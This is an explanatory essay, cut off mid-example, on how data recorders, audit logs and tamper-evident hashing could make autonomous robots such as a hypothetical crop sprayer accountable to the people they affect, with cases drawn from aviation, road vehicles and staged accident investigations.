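# Audit trails and reviewable records for autonomous robots

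## What a record has to do for someone to be held to account

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each movement. These robots drive, mow, dig, carry loads and spray crops, often with nobody nearby. When one injures a passer-by or ruins a crop, there may be no witness who can say what happened, and investigators depend heavily on whatever data the robot stored. A robot's *log* is the time-stamped data it stores about its own sensing, decisions and movements. A log serves as an *audit trail* if someone other than the robot's maker can use it to reconstruct and check what happened, which machine and software acted, and on whose authority.

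Take a robot sprayer that treats a wheat field with herbicide one night. The farmer has hired a contracting firm, which runs the robot and is therefore its *operator*. One company built the machine, and another wrote the software that tells weeds from wheat. Nobody is in the field while the robot works. A week later a neighbour finds curled, yellow leaves on the beans along her side of the boundary. Drifting spray can do that, but so can disease, or somebody else's spraying. To get anywhere she needs answers to five questions:

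- Which machine was it?
- What did it do that night?
- Why did it do that?
- Who answers for it?
- How can she get redress?

She is one of the *affected people*, who bear the effects of a robot's actions but may not own or operate it. She starts without access to any of the data.

### Answering to a forum

Data from the robot could help answer the first four questions. The last one depends on whether anybody has to answer to her, or to someone acting on her complaint. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens, a scholar of public administration, wrote this definition for European Union institutions, and other writers use the word far more loosely. Cranefield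 and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. The narrow definition is useful because an observer can check whether a given arrangement meets each part of it.

At first, the neighbour's position meets very little of Bovens's definition of accountability. She can ring the contractor and ask what happened, but if the contractor has no duty to reply and nothing to fear from her opinion, she is not a forum in his sense. A court is a forum, and so is an inspectorate that can demand documents and impose a fine. Bovens also counts ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but can be very effective in securing redress. For this reason he writes of "consequences" where other authors write of sanctions. He holds that consequences must be possible, even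 if the forum never imposes them, because otherwise the actor is merely providing information.

Account-giving usually has three stages. The actor informs the forum, the two debate the conduct, and the forum judges it. A log is used mainly in the first stage, although the forum may return to it during the debate. If the contractor sent the neighbour the sprayer's entire log, with many thousands of lines of positions and valve settings, that would be transparent. Bovens treats transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because publishing information does not oblige any particular forum to scrutinise it.

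Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, apply the same definition to AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks without a person approving each step. They argue that a log may be evidence within the accountability procedure but is not the procedure itself. An operator can hold a complete technical trace even though the person affected was never notified, has no identifier for the action and doesn't know how to get it corrected. Shi and DiFranzo also examined 63 public papers and documents about such agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37, a means of recovering from a wrong action in two, and a means for people to contest an action in one. They chose documents rich in technical detail, the subject was mostly software rather than field machinery, and developers may have built controls that they never described in public. Still, the gap is wide enough to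 suggest that people who build agents write far more about recording actions than about remedying them.

A forum with powers but no evidence also struggles to hold anyone to account. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) imagine an elderly woman who falls at home while her assistance robot fails to call for help. Her family would have to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong, and the manufacturer itself might be unable to find out. A court hearing the neighbour's claim could examine leaf samples and weather reports, but without the log it would have only the contractor's word for what the sprayer did.

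### Four kinds of requirement

Rules and proposals for reviewable robots make four kinds of demand, and each addresses a different question of the neighbour's.

| Requirement | What it demands | Question it addresses | What it could supply in the sprayer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Time-stamped data on what the robot sensed, decided and did | What did it do? | Position, speed, wind readings and nozzle settings through the night |
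| Identity | A dependable link between a physical machine, its software version and a responsible party | Which machine was it? | Serial number, software version and the contractor's name |
| *Provenance* | The documented chain from an instruction, through software and other machines, to a physical act | Who answers for it? | The farmer's order, the contractor's job plan, the weed map and the command that opened the nozzle |
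| *Explanation* | A statement of why the robot took a particular action, addressed to a particular person | Why did it do that? | An account, in terms the neighbour can follow, of why it sprayed close to her boundary |

The four depend on one another. If the contractor owns six identical sprayers, a log with no identity attached could have come from any of them. An explanation is hard to test without a log. If the contractor says the wind was below the permitted limit, a forum can check that claim against the stored wind readings. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may also generate the explanation that justifies the action, which is another reason to want evidence from outside the explanation.

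A record needs provenance because responsibility is spread across people. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which outsiders often cannot tell who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. One response is to hold the whole organisation to account and let it work out which individuals were responsible. That would help the neighbour if the fault lay inside the contracting firm, but it helps less when the farmer, the contractor, the manufacturer and the software company can each blame another.

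People also need different amounts of detail. A developer looking for a fault wants the full sequence of events and errors. According to Shi and DiFranzo, an affected third party may need only the action that involved them, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and a route to correction. A full log might therefore contain more detail than the neighbour can use and still lack the contractor's address.

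Meeting the four requirements would not answer her fifth question. Cranefield and Oren, drawing on research into public services, list the remedies that can follow a failure: correcting the error (redress in the strict sense), sanctions against those responsible, compensation, and a guarantee that the failure will not recur. Each remedy needs someone with the power to order it or a party willing to grant it. Compensation also needs a figure for the lost beans, and the sprayer's work did not require measuring them.

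### The parts of a robot

How a robot works determines what it can record. Winfield and colleagues give a deliberately simplified description of all intelligent robots as having three main subsystems: sensors that collect data, a decision process that works on the data, and actuators that carry out the resulting commands. On the sprayer, the sensors might be cameras, a satellite positioning receiver and a wind gauge. The decision process is software on an onboard computer, and the actuators are the wheel motors, the pump and the nozzle valves. The cycle repeats many times a second, and a recorder stores samples of the data and commands that pass between the subsystems.

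Engineers can write the decision software as explicit rules, such as a line of code that closes the nozzles when the wind exceeds a set speed. An investigator can read that line and compare it with what happened. A learned controller, by contrast, is typically a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network gives good answers on many example images. For each camera frame, the network combines the pixel values with its weights to produce a score for how likely a plant is to be a weed, and a nozzle opens if the score is high enough. The log can hold the frame, the score and the command. With a saved copy of the weights, an engineer can run the same frame again and should get essentially the same score, but can't read the reason for it in the weights. Researchers in *interpretability* study how a trained model computes its outputs,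 which is a different task from recording them. A sprayer may well combine the two designs, with a written wind limit around a learned weed detector, in which case an investigator could read the rule behind only some of its actions.

### Three purposes of a record

A record of the night could help engineers learn from the accident, show an inspector whether the operator followed the rules, or help a court decide who should pay. Experience in aviation and road transport suggests that one good log will not serve all three purposes.

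Investigators who want to learn from an accident need a broad record to work out what happened, why it happened and what to change. Much of that record lies outside the machine. In Winfield and colleagues' imagined case of the woman's fall, investigators recover 24 hours of data from the robot. The data show an intermittent connection to the home's communication hub and faulty sensor readings, but include no entry for the fall. Interviews reveal that a cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant every week, which probably caused the faulty readings. The investigators recommend a backup communication system, among other changes, and advise the cleaner to stop using disinfectant on the robot, but they do not say who was at fault.

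Safety investigators avoid assigning fault so that staff will speak openly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) makes preventing future accidents the sole objective of an air safety investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. It also restricts the use of flight data recordings for other purposes, although a court or other competent authority may order disclosure where the benefits outweigh the harm to safety investigations. Under a similar regime for farm robots, the neighbour could expect a public report on the causes but would have to pursue her claim in separate proceedings.

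An inspector checking compliance wants something narrower, and wants it for uneventful nights as well as bad ones. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which drafts international vehicle rules, has recommendations for a recorder in self-driving vehicles called the "data storage system for automated driving" (DSSAD). UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* calls for a time-stamped entry whenever the automated system switches on or off, leaves the conditions it was designed for, or falls back to a safer mode. An inspector can tell from these entries whether the system stayed within bounds. For the sprayer, some of the bounds would come from its instructions, which European Union machinery law requires to describe the machine's intended use and warn against known kinds of misuse. A compliance record could show that the contractor respected every limit and still not help the neighbour,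 because a sprayer that keeps to its limits may still damage beans.

Deciding liability requires evidence about people and firms, such as who had control at the time, who approved the job, and whether anyone had warned the contractor about a faulty wind gauge. Courts, insurers and the parties themselves read the record, and at least one of them has an interest in disputing what it appears to prove.

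UNECE's vehicle experts struggled to agree on which of these purposes their recorder should serve. Their informal group on vehicle recorders had met 56 times between 2019 and its May 2022 report, but according to the session notes in UNECE's *DSSAD*, it was still reflecting on the device's purpose. Some experts preferred to focus on how well the automated system performed, while others also had crash reconstruction and liability in mind. The choice affects the design because a list of mode changes may be enough to check performance, whereas reconstructing a crash takes a continuous series of speeds and sensor readings. The later guidance recommends recording both kinds of data.

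### From flight recorders to robots

The idea of a compulsory recorder comes from aviation, where US regulators needed three attempts to impose one. A 1941 rule lapsed during the war because airlines could not maintain the equipment, and regulators withdrew a second rule in 1948, the day before it was due to take effect, because no reliable device was available, according to the official chronology reproduced in aiREFORM's *This Day in FAA History*. The third rule, the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Flight Recorders* (1957), required a recorder after 15 July 1958 on airplanes of more than 12,500 pounds certified to fly above 25,000 feet. The device had to record time, airspeed, altitude, vertical acceleration and heading.

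The 1957 arguments over requiring flight recorders on airplanes would be familiar to a robot manufacturer today. Supporters estimated that recorders might have been of some value in about a quarter of the accidents the Board's analysts had studied, and said they would remove much conjecture and personal opinion. Opponents thought the share was very small and estimated that recorders would cost the scheduled airlines about $9 million over five years. The Board compromised by requiring recorders on the new high-altitude types, about which it knew little. It exempted lower-flying airplanes, partly because of the cost and partly because the industry had long experience with them. An amendment in 1960 dropped the altitude limit. By the Board's reasoning, recorders are most useful on machines that nobody has operated for long, which would seem to favour fitting them to new kinds of robot.

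Car manufacturers, by contrast, began installing recorders voluntarily. *Event Data Recorders* (2006), a rule from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, standardised the data these devices captured in passenger cars and other light vehicles, which do not include field sprayers. It required them to store five seconds of data before a crash, with two readings a second. Five seconds was often too short to capture the critical manoeuvres when a car left the road or crashed at an intersection. In 2024, NHTSA decided to require 20 seconds at ten readings a second, which raises the number of readings for each quantity from about ten to about 200. Manufacturers objected to the timetable, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) now phases the change in from September 2028.

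Winfield and Jirotka (2017) argued in *The case for an ethical black box* that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, continuously storing sensor data and relevant internal status. A draft open standard for this "ethical black box" has since followed. Winfield and Jirotka considered the device an essential part of establishing accountability and responsibility because it would help investigators discover how and why a robot caused an accident. Their proposal combines investigating accidents with establishing responsibility, two purposes that aviation law deliberately separates. Later work by Winfield and colleagues describes that separation as normal practice in accident investigation.

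Aviation also has a standing investigation authority, which the robot proposal could not supply. An airliner's recorder goes to this authority, which has legal powers to seize it, read it and question the people involved. Winfield and colleagues found no established process for investigating accidents involving robots that work among the public, and they leave open whom to call when one happens.

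## What a robot's recorder stores

Robot accidents may have no established investigator, but there is a detailed proposal for the data one would want. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open standard that lists each data field the recorder should store. The draft is for robots that interact directly with people, so it doesn't cover a field sprayer. It is still specific enough to show what an investigator might find on a similar recorder after the night the neighbour is asking about.

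### The ethical black box, field by field

The recorder logs sensor readings, the robot's decisions, and the commanded and actual positions of its actuators. These data flow only from the robot to the recorder because, as Winfield explained in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), the recorder must not interfere with the robot's operation. A software fault in the recorder should never open a nozzle or stop a wheel. The recorder can still send requests to the robot. For one small wheeled robot, Winfield expected the recorder to request data over a network and the robot to reply.

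One-way flow has drawbacks. Winfield and colleagues would like the recorder to help a robot answer when its user asks "Why did you just do that?", but they acknowledge in a footnote that the robot would then have to read its own recorder, which breaks the one-way rule. A strictly passive recorder also cannot signal a fault to the robot, so the sprayer could treat a whole field while its recorder stored nothing.

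The draft defines three types of record.

| Record type | Number kept | Main contents | Use in the sprayer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | The robot's name and manufacturer, and a responsible person's contact details | Connects the log to a machine and a person |
| Data data | One | How many robot data records the device holds, with the dates and times of the oldest and newest | Shows whether the night in question is still in storage |
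| Robot data | As many as fit | Time-stamped sensor readings, actuator positions, images, commands and decisions | Shows what the sprayer did |

Each record is plain text, so an investigator would not need the manufacturer's software to open it. It starts with a label, its length, and the date and time, followed by labelled fields and a checksum. The checksum is a short code that helps detect accidental corruption but offers little protection against deliberate changes. In the draft's example, a two-wheeled robot stores its battery level, the angles of both wheels, readings from eight infrared sensors, its wifi status, and a decision code with the reason "obstacle detected". According to a comment beside the entry, the robot was turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right.

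A robot data record has timestamps from both the recorder's clock and the robot's clock, in case the two disagree. This would matter to the neighbour if her expert wanted to match nozzle openings to gusts at a nearby weather station, because an error of a few minutes could change the answer. The draft also has separate fields for the position the controller demanded of an actuator and the position the actuator reached. On the sprayer, these could show her whether the controller commanded it to spray close to the boundary or a valve stuck open after a command to close.

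Almost all of these fields are optional. A robot data record must contain only the opening label, length, date and time, the robot's clock time, and the checksum. Winfield and colleagues presumably left the rest optional because robots carry different sensors. A recorder could therefore meet the requirements for each record without storing any sensor readings, movements or decisions.

The decision field comes closest to answering the neighbour's "why" question, but the draft standard does not require it. A manufacturer can omit the field, or store a decision code and leave the reason blank. The draft also lets the manufacturer or operator choose what each numeric code means, so an investigator who found "0020" without a reason would need their list of codes to interpret it.

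The draft's actuator fields could hold data on a sprayer's nozzles, but the draft has no dedicated fields for other data a sprayer would need, such as satellite position, wind speed and spray pressure. Those could go into a field whose contents each manufacturer defines, but then two makes of sprayer might store wind speed differently, and investigators would lose some of the benefit of a standard.

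Someone has to decide in advance what a robot's recorder will keep. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) describes another robot black box, by Mitrevski and colleagues, which monitors the messages between a robot's software components and stores only the types that someone has configured beforehand. If nobody had included the wind gauge's messages, investigators could not recover its readings from the recorder.

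In the draft, the device has room for a fixed number of robot data records. Once full, it overwrites the oldest, so it always holds the most recent activity. The draft describes no way of locking records after an incident, so if the contractor kept using the sprayer, it would gradually overwrite the records from the night in question.

The standard has made little visible progress since 2022. Winfield announced the draft in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). He called it incomplete because it covered only the data and their format, and promised further versions. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) still described it as a draft specification. The standard's developers have presented it to robotics experts and policy makers at a UK parliamentary round table, according to the Responsible Technology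 Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*. No later version seems to have appeared, and no regulator seems to have adopted the standard.

### How long the storage lasts

A recorder that overwrites its oldest data covers a period equal to its capacity divided by the rate at which it writes:

coverage in seconds = capacity in bytes ÷ (bytes per record × records per second)

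Suppose the sprayer's recorder has 64 GB of storage, or 64 billion bytes. The draft's example of a robot data record is roughly 200 characters long, at one byte per character. At one record a second, the storage would last 320 million seconds, or about ten years. Storing one 100 kB image a second would instead fill it in 640,000 seconds, or about 7.4 days, and storing 30 images a second would fill it in about six hours.

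The draft suggests recording less often, with sensor and actuator readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten. But it stores images as hexadecimal text, which doubles their size by using two characters for each byte. With 100 kB images, these settings would give about 37 days of recording.

Research robots can produce far more data than this. *Boxi* (2025) describes a package of cameras, laser scanners and motion sensors that records about 25 GB in ten minutes. One set of cameras produces more than half of that, while the motion sensors and status data add only about 100 MB.

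| What the recorder writes | Bytes per second | Time before 64 GB fills |
|---|---|---|
| One 200-byte record a second | 200 | About 10 years |
| The draft's suggested timings, with 100 kB images | About 20,000 | About 37 days |
| One 100 kB image a second | 100,000 | About 7.4 days |
| Thirty 100 kB images a second | 3 million | About 6 hours |
| Everything from *Boxi*'s sensors | About 42 million | About 26 minutes |

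The neighbour noticed the damage to her beans after a week. If the recorder had run continuously and stored one image a second, she would have had about ten hours left to find the contractor and persuade it to save the data. If it ran only while the sprayer worked, for eight hours a night, the same storage would cover 22 nights. At 30 images a second, the recorder would have overwritten the first two hours of an eight-hour night before morning. Damage that takes longer to show, such as a poor harvest months later, would appear after the data had been overwritten at every setting in the table except the one without images.

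Images would be useful evidence because they could show what the weed detector had in view when a nozzle opened. But in the draft's design, images and ordinary readings share one sequence of records, so large images displace small readings about nozzles and wheels. Storing the readings separately would prevent this. Reserving 1 GB of the 64 GB for 200-byte records would preserve 58 days of continuous readings at one per second, however many images the cameras took.

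Engineers can also save space by recording only changes. *Autonomous mobile robot operations in production logistics* (Klein and Jeong, 2026) provides data from a transport robot that worked nine eight-hour shifts in a laboratory. The system checked the robot's state at a fixed frequency but stored it only when a value had changed, which produced 140,386 records, or about one every two seconds. At 200 bytes each, they would occupy 28 MB. However, a gap in such a log might mean either that nothing changed or that the recorder had stopped working.

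Klein and Jeong also kept records of each job and of how the dispatching software divided it into tasks. A recorder on the robot may not contain these, because other software usually produces and stores them. An analyst with all of these records can check whether a late job resulted from a delayed order, a long wait at a station or an obstruction on the route. The sprayer's recorder might likewise show that a nozzle opened near the boundary, but not that the contractor's job plan had put the boundary in the wrong place.

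A more drastic way to save space is to keep detailed data only when something goes wrong. *Governance, Accountability, and Regulatory Compliance of AI-Driven Autonomous Drilling Control Systems* (Hnatushenko, Khomenko and colleagues, 2026) proposes a recorder for drilling rigs whose software adjusts the drill about five times a second. For each adjustment, the recorder would store the inputs, the chosen action, up to three rejected alternatives, the software's confidence in each, and any human override. It would hold the latest 60 seconds of data and save them permanently only after an anomaly, such as a pressure spike or a sudden drop in confidence.

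Hnatushenko and colleagues justify the short buffer by estimating that a full log of a several-week drilling operation would take up petabytes (millions of gigabytes). That estimate looks too high. Four weeks at five adjustments a second is about 12 million adjustments, so even one petabyte would mean about 80 MB for each. The inputs they list, such as pressure, torque and vibration spectra, should need much less. At 10 kB per adjustment, the full log would take up about 120 GB.

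The short buffer also suits sudden failures better than delayed ones. Hnatushenko and colleagues note that a crew may need hours to discover that an earlier decision caused a borehole to collapse. By then the buffer would have discarded the relevant minute, unless the decision triggered an anomaly when the software made it. Spray drift poses the same problem, because a sprayer can work normally, with no pressure spike or loss of confidence, while the wind carries herbicide over the boundary.

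### Recorders in road vehicles

Car manufacturers have used triggered recording for decades. An event data recorder permanently saves a few seconds of data when a crash passes a set threshold. Chen and Hynd (2025) point out in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of technical advice to the UK government, that these devices typically record only crashes severe enough to deploy airbags. A collision that badly injures a pedestrian or cyclist may therefore go unrecorded.

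Vehicle regulators are trying to close this gap. *UN R160*, a page on the vehicle-rules tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, summarises a 2026 proposal to change what triggers a recording, add data on collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, and take readings more often.

The UN rule on event data recorders, as published by the European Union, also excludes audio, video, the vehicle's location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. These exclusions protect drivers' privacy, but an investigator must use other evidence to establish when and where a crash happened. A sprayer with such a recorder might record a collision with a fence post, but it would record nothing about drift during a night's spraying, and the neighbour couldn't use it to show that the machine had been beside her field.

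Automated driving creates a need for different data. As SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from an engineering standards body, notes, the automated system may be the only witness to a collision when no human is driving. The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), described earlier, is meant to supply some of this evidence. Besides showing when the automated system was driving, it logs time-stamped flags for events such as these, according to Chen and Hynd:

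- a request for a person to take over
- the start of an emergency manoeuvre
- a collision
- a severe failure of the system or its sensors

When a triggering event occurs, the DSSAD also records a continuous series of more detailed data. Chen and Hynd's project team separated "must have" data from "nice to have" data and wrote worked examples of accidents to justify each priority item. The team wanted enough information to understand an incident without burdening manufacturers with unnecessary recording.

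Chen and Hynd explain that in Great Britain, a flag showing that the automated system was driving could establish that the company authorised to put it on the road was liable, rather than the person on board. The same flag would be of little use to the neighbour, whose case depends on the wind, the nozzles and the distance to the boundary. Nobody was in the sprayer or expected to take over, so the flag might read "on" from dusk to dawn.

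### The 2026 vehicle rules

UN vehicle regulators adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026). The rules make the DSSAD a general requirement for automated driving and require manufacturers to monitor and report on their vehicles' performance after deployment (UN News, 2026).

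One legal instrument is a global technical regulation that China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed together. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Regulation No. 185 will take effect when that period ends in January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

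Regulation No. 185 would require more than a list of handovers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that in April the expert group responsible for vehicle recorders agreed that visual images should be mandatory, from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. Fourteen seconds of 100 kB images at 30 a second would take up about 42 MB, so 64 GB could hold roughly 1,500 such events. Detailed images of collisions are practical to store with triggered recording, but not with continuous recording.

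CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the association of European car parts suppliers, warns that excessive retention requirements could raise cloud storage costs. The calculation above suggests that storing a short clip from each triggering event is unlikely to be the main expense. Costs would rise much faster if manufacturers had to keep continuous data from whole fleets.

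National governments are adding their own rules:

- **United Kingdom:** Manufacturers that want a car with automated lane keeping listed as self-driving must state how long its DSSAD retains data and how to download them, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.
- **China:** The government is preparing mandatory standards that build on the global regulation with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).
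- **Russia:** The government plans a bill that would require "black boxes" in driverless vehicles and could take effect in 2027. It would assign responsibility for a crash according to its cause, as Sergeeva (2026) reported in *Беспилотные автомобили оснастят защитой от хакеров и «чёрными ящиками»*.

None of the UN requirements would directly help the neighbour. GlobalAutoRegs (2026)'s summary of Regulation No. 185 lists passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, but not farm machinery. The regulation therefore would not require a recorder on the robot that sprayed the herbicide, although it would require one on a self-driving van that delivered the herbicide to the farm.

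### What the car's data showed in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and published its report in 2019. The car's data allowed the Board to reconstruct what the system had detected in the last few seconds:

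| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | It repeatedly changed its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 seconds | It determined that a collision was imminent, and a built-in one-second delay began |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ended, the system began to plan a slowdown and an alarm sounded |
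| 0.02 seconds | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

The operator braked only after the impact. The sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before it, which rules out a detection failure as the explanation. But each time the system reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and they had added the one-second delay to prevent unnecessary emergency braking.

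The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. Video from inside the car helped establish this. The Board also blamed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its poor supervision of operators and its failure to guard against the complacency that automation can produce. Uber had earlier reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It could review the videos of its operators but rarely did. The Board also criticised Arizona's oversight of automated vehicle testing.

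The car's log did not contain these organisational causes. An investigator using only the timeline might have recommended better classification software and missed the decision to leave one person supervising a monotonous task. The Board had to study the company's procedures and speak to its staff to learn about that decision. Winfield and colleagues note that national investigators can examine regulation and the interactions between organisations, whereas a company's internal investigation usually stays within the company. In the sprayer's case, an internal review might find a faulty wind gauge but pay less attention to pressure from the farmer to finish before rain.

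### A staged accident with a known cause

The Tempe investigators had no independent way to check their account of the crash. An account of a staged accident can be checked because the organisers know what happened. Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged an accident in February 2024, with volunteers playing the people involved (*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, 2024). Their two investigators knew only the type of robot.

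The robot was an upper-body exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer lift heavy objects. Its ethical black box stored 12 values once a second. Four came from sensors on the wearer's upper arms that detect electrical activity in the muscles, and two were the resulting commands to the elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. The exoskeleton sent the data by Bluetooth to a laptop, which saved it as a simple table.

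In the story, a warehouse worker called Paul wears the exoskeleton to lift boxes while his colleague Mike supervises. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike accuses Paul of using the exoskeleton's added strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and keeps working unsupervised. A box falls on his face, and he later says the exoskeleton had stopped responding. His manager suspects he was upset and made a wrong movement.

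The investigators interviewed everyone before examining the log. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike. But an unplanned fault had kept the recorder from capturing the muscle-sensor data, so the investigators had low confidence in this conclusion. Even a complete log might have left some doubt, because a shove can take less than a second and fall between two readings, and someone can push with his body without bending his elbows.

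The investigators were highly confident about why Paul fell. Every value in the log had dropped to zero when he fell, which indicated that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, as the organisers had deliberately disconnected it. The finding supported Paul's account over his manager's theory, although the investigators also held Paul responsible for working unsupervised. They recommended a fail-safe to stop the exoskeleton from freezing under load after a power failure, and an alarm for the wearer if the muscle sensors failed.

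Winfield and colleagues describe the zeros as unambiguous evidence of power loss, but the debriefing afterwards revealed that a fault in the recorder could also produce a log full of zeros. They therefore suggested adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is powered up and working. Zeros would then fit a loss of power if the heartbeat was also missing, and would otherwise point to a problem with the data. In this case, Paul's account and the stiffness of the exoskeleton's arm when the paramedic arrived also supported the investigators' conclusion.

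This was a single exercise, run by people who had developed the recorder and wanted to show its value, but it showed that a log can be strong evidence about one event and weak evidence about another on the same day. The investigators struggled to interpret the muscle-sensor and control data without an exoskeleton expert on their team, and asked for software that could plot the values or replay the movements. In hindsight, they would have read the log before the interviews so they could ask more specific questions. They also saw a risk in starting there, because a log can be persuasive while recording only part of what happened.

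## Protecting the record from alteration and loss

The neighbour can rely on a log only if she can rule out that somebody changed it. The contractor controls the machine that holds the sprayer's log, and may lose money if the log shows strong wind near her boundary. It is very difficult to prevent every edit by someone who has the machine and plenty of time, so engineers usually aim for a *tamper-evident* log, which lets an examiner detect later changes or deletions but does not prevent them.

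### What a checksum catches

The recorder in the ethical black box draft computes a checksum by running each record's characters through a fixed calculation. An investigator can repeat the calculation, and a different result means that something in the record has changed. Winfield and colleagues have not yet chosen which calculation to use. They ask for a 64-bit checksum, but the field for it has only eight hexadecimal characters, enough for 32 bits. Even a 32-bit checksum would catch nearly all accidental damage, because a randomly corrupted record would have about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching its old checksum.

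Forgery is much easier, because the calculation involves no secret. Suppose the contractor changes a wind reading from 6.8 to 2.8 metres per second. It can run the same function on the edited record and replace the old checksum, and the record will pass the check. Each checksum also covers only one record, so deleting a record leaves the other checksums valid. The draft keeps a count of the stored records, but a forger could change the count and its checksum too.

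### Linking the records

A hash chain makes each record's code depend on every earlier record. It uses a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into a 256-bit code called a hash. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. For each record rᵢ, the recorder computes

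hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where H is the hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous record. The first record has no predecessor, so the recorder uses a fixed starting value. Here are three records from the sprayer, with invented four-character hashes in place of the real 64 characters:

| Record | Content | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 02:14:00, wind 5.9 m/s, nozzle 7 open | H(r₁, 0000) | 9c41 |
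| r₂ | 02:14:01, wind 6.8 m/s, nozzle 7 open | H(r₂, 9c41) | e07b |
| r₃ | 02:14:02, wind 6.5 m/s, nozzle 7 closed | H(r₃, e07b) | 52da |

The contractor now changes the wind in r₂ to 2.8. An examiner who works down the table gets 9c41 for r₁, as stored, but the edited r₂ gives 1f96 instead of e07b. If the contractor also replaces e07b with 1f96, the mismatch moves to r₃, because r₃ combined with 1f96 gives a8c3 instead of 52da. Deleting r₂ also causes a mismatch at r₃.

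But the contractor has the whole chain, so it can also replace 52da and every hash after it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) uses a SHA-256 chain of this kind in a draft logging format for AI agents, posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Sharif estimates that preparing and hashing a record takes about 0.11 milliseconds on ordinary hardware. At that speed, the contractor could rebuild an eight-hour night of one-second records in about three seconds, and the new chain would pass every check. Removing the end of the log is even easier, because the chain is still valid if the contractor deletes everything after r₁.

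### Lodging a hash with an outsider

The contractor can no longer rebuild or shorten the chain undetected once someone else holds a copy of the latest hash. Suppose the sprayer sends 52da to an inspectorate. The changed chain will end in a different hash, and with a real hash function the contractor cannot practically construct false records that end in the same one. The inspectorate needs to store only 32 bytes, from which it can learn almost nothing about the job.

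The contractor can still rewrite any records made since the sprayer last lodged a hash. If the sprayer sends one hash at dawn, the whole night's records can be edited until then. Sending a hash every minute would reduce the exposed part to 60 records, but a sprayer without a phone signal would have to wait to send it.

A time-stamping authority, a service that signs a hash together with the time, could also serve as the outsider. Its stamp shows that a version of the log existed by a certain time, but not that it was the only version. A contractor could have both a true log and a doctored one stamped, then produce whichever suited it. To prevent this, the outsider would need to accept only one chain from each machine.

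Some recorders overwrite their oldest data when storage fills up. An examiner can still check the surviving records if the recorder kept the hash that came just before them, but can't tell from the gap alone whether the recorder overwrote the earlier records or somebody erased them. Storage capacity can help distinguish the two, since a device with room for 320 million records that holds only 10,000 did not run out of space.

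### Signatures and Merkle trees

A digital signature links a record to whoever holds a particular key. The signer uses a secret private key to compute the signature from the record's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the private key, the contractor could not produce a valid signature for an edited record. But if the key is in an ordinary file on the sprayer's computer, the contractor can sign the edited version. A chip that never releases its key makes the key harder to copy, but someone may still be able to feed the chip false records to sign.

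Who signs the entries therefore matters. In the IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft for AI agents, the platform that operates the log signs each entry, so an agent cannot forge its own audit trail. This would help the neighbour most if the platform were independent of everyone she might sue, including the manufacturer.

A hash chain is also awkward when the contractor wants to disclose only part of a log. To check one early record against the lodged hash, the neighbour's expert would need all the later records, including those from other customers' fields. A Merkle tree avoids this. The recorder hashes each record separately, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. The outsider keeps the root.

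Suppose four records have the hashes a, b, c and d. The recorder computes H(a, b) and H(c, d), and then combines them to get the root. To prove that the second record belongs to the set, the contractor hands over that record together with a and H(c, d). The expert then takes these steps:

1. Hash the record to get b.
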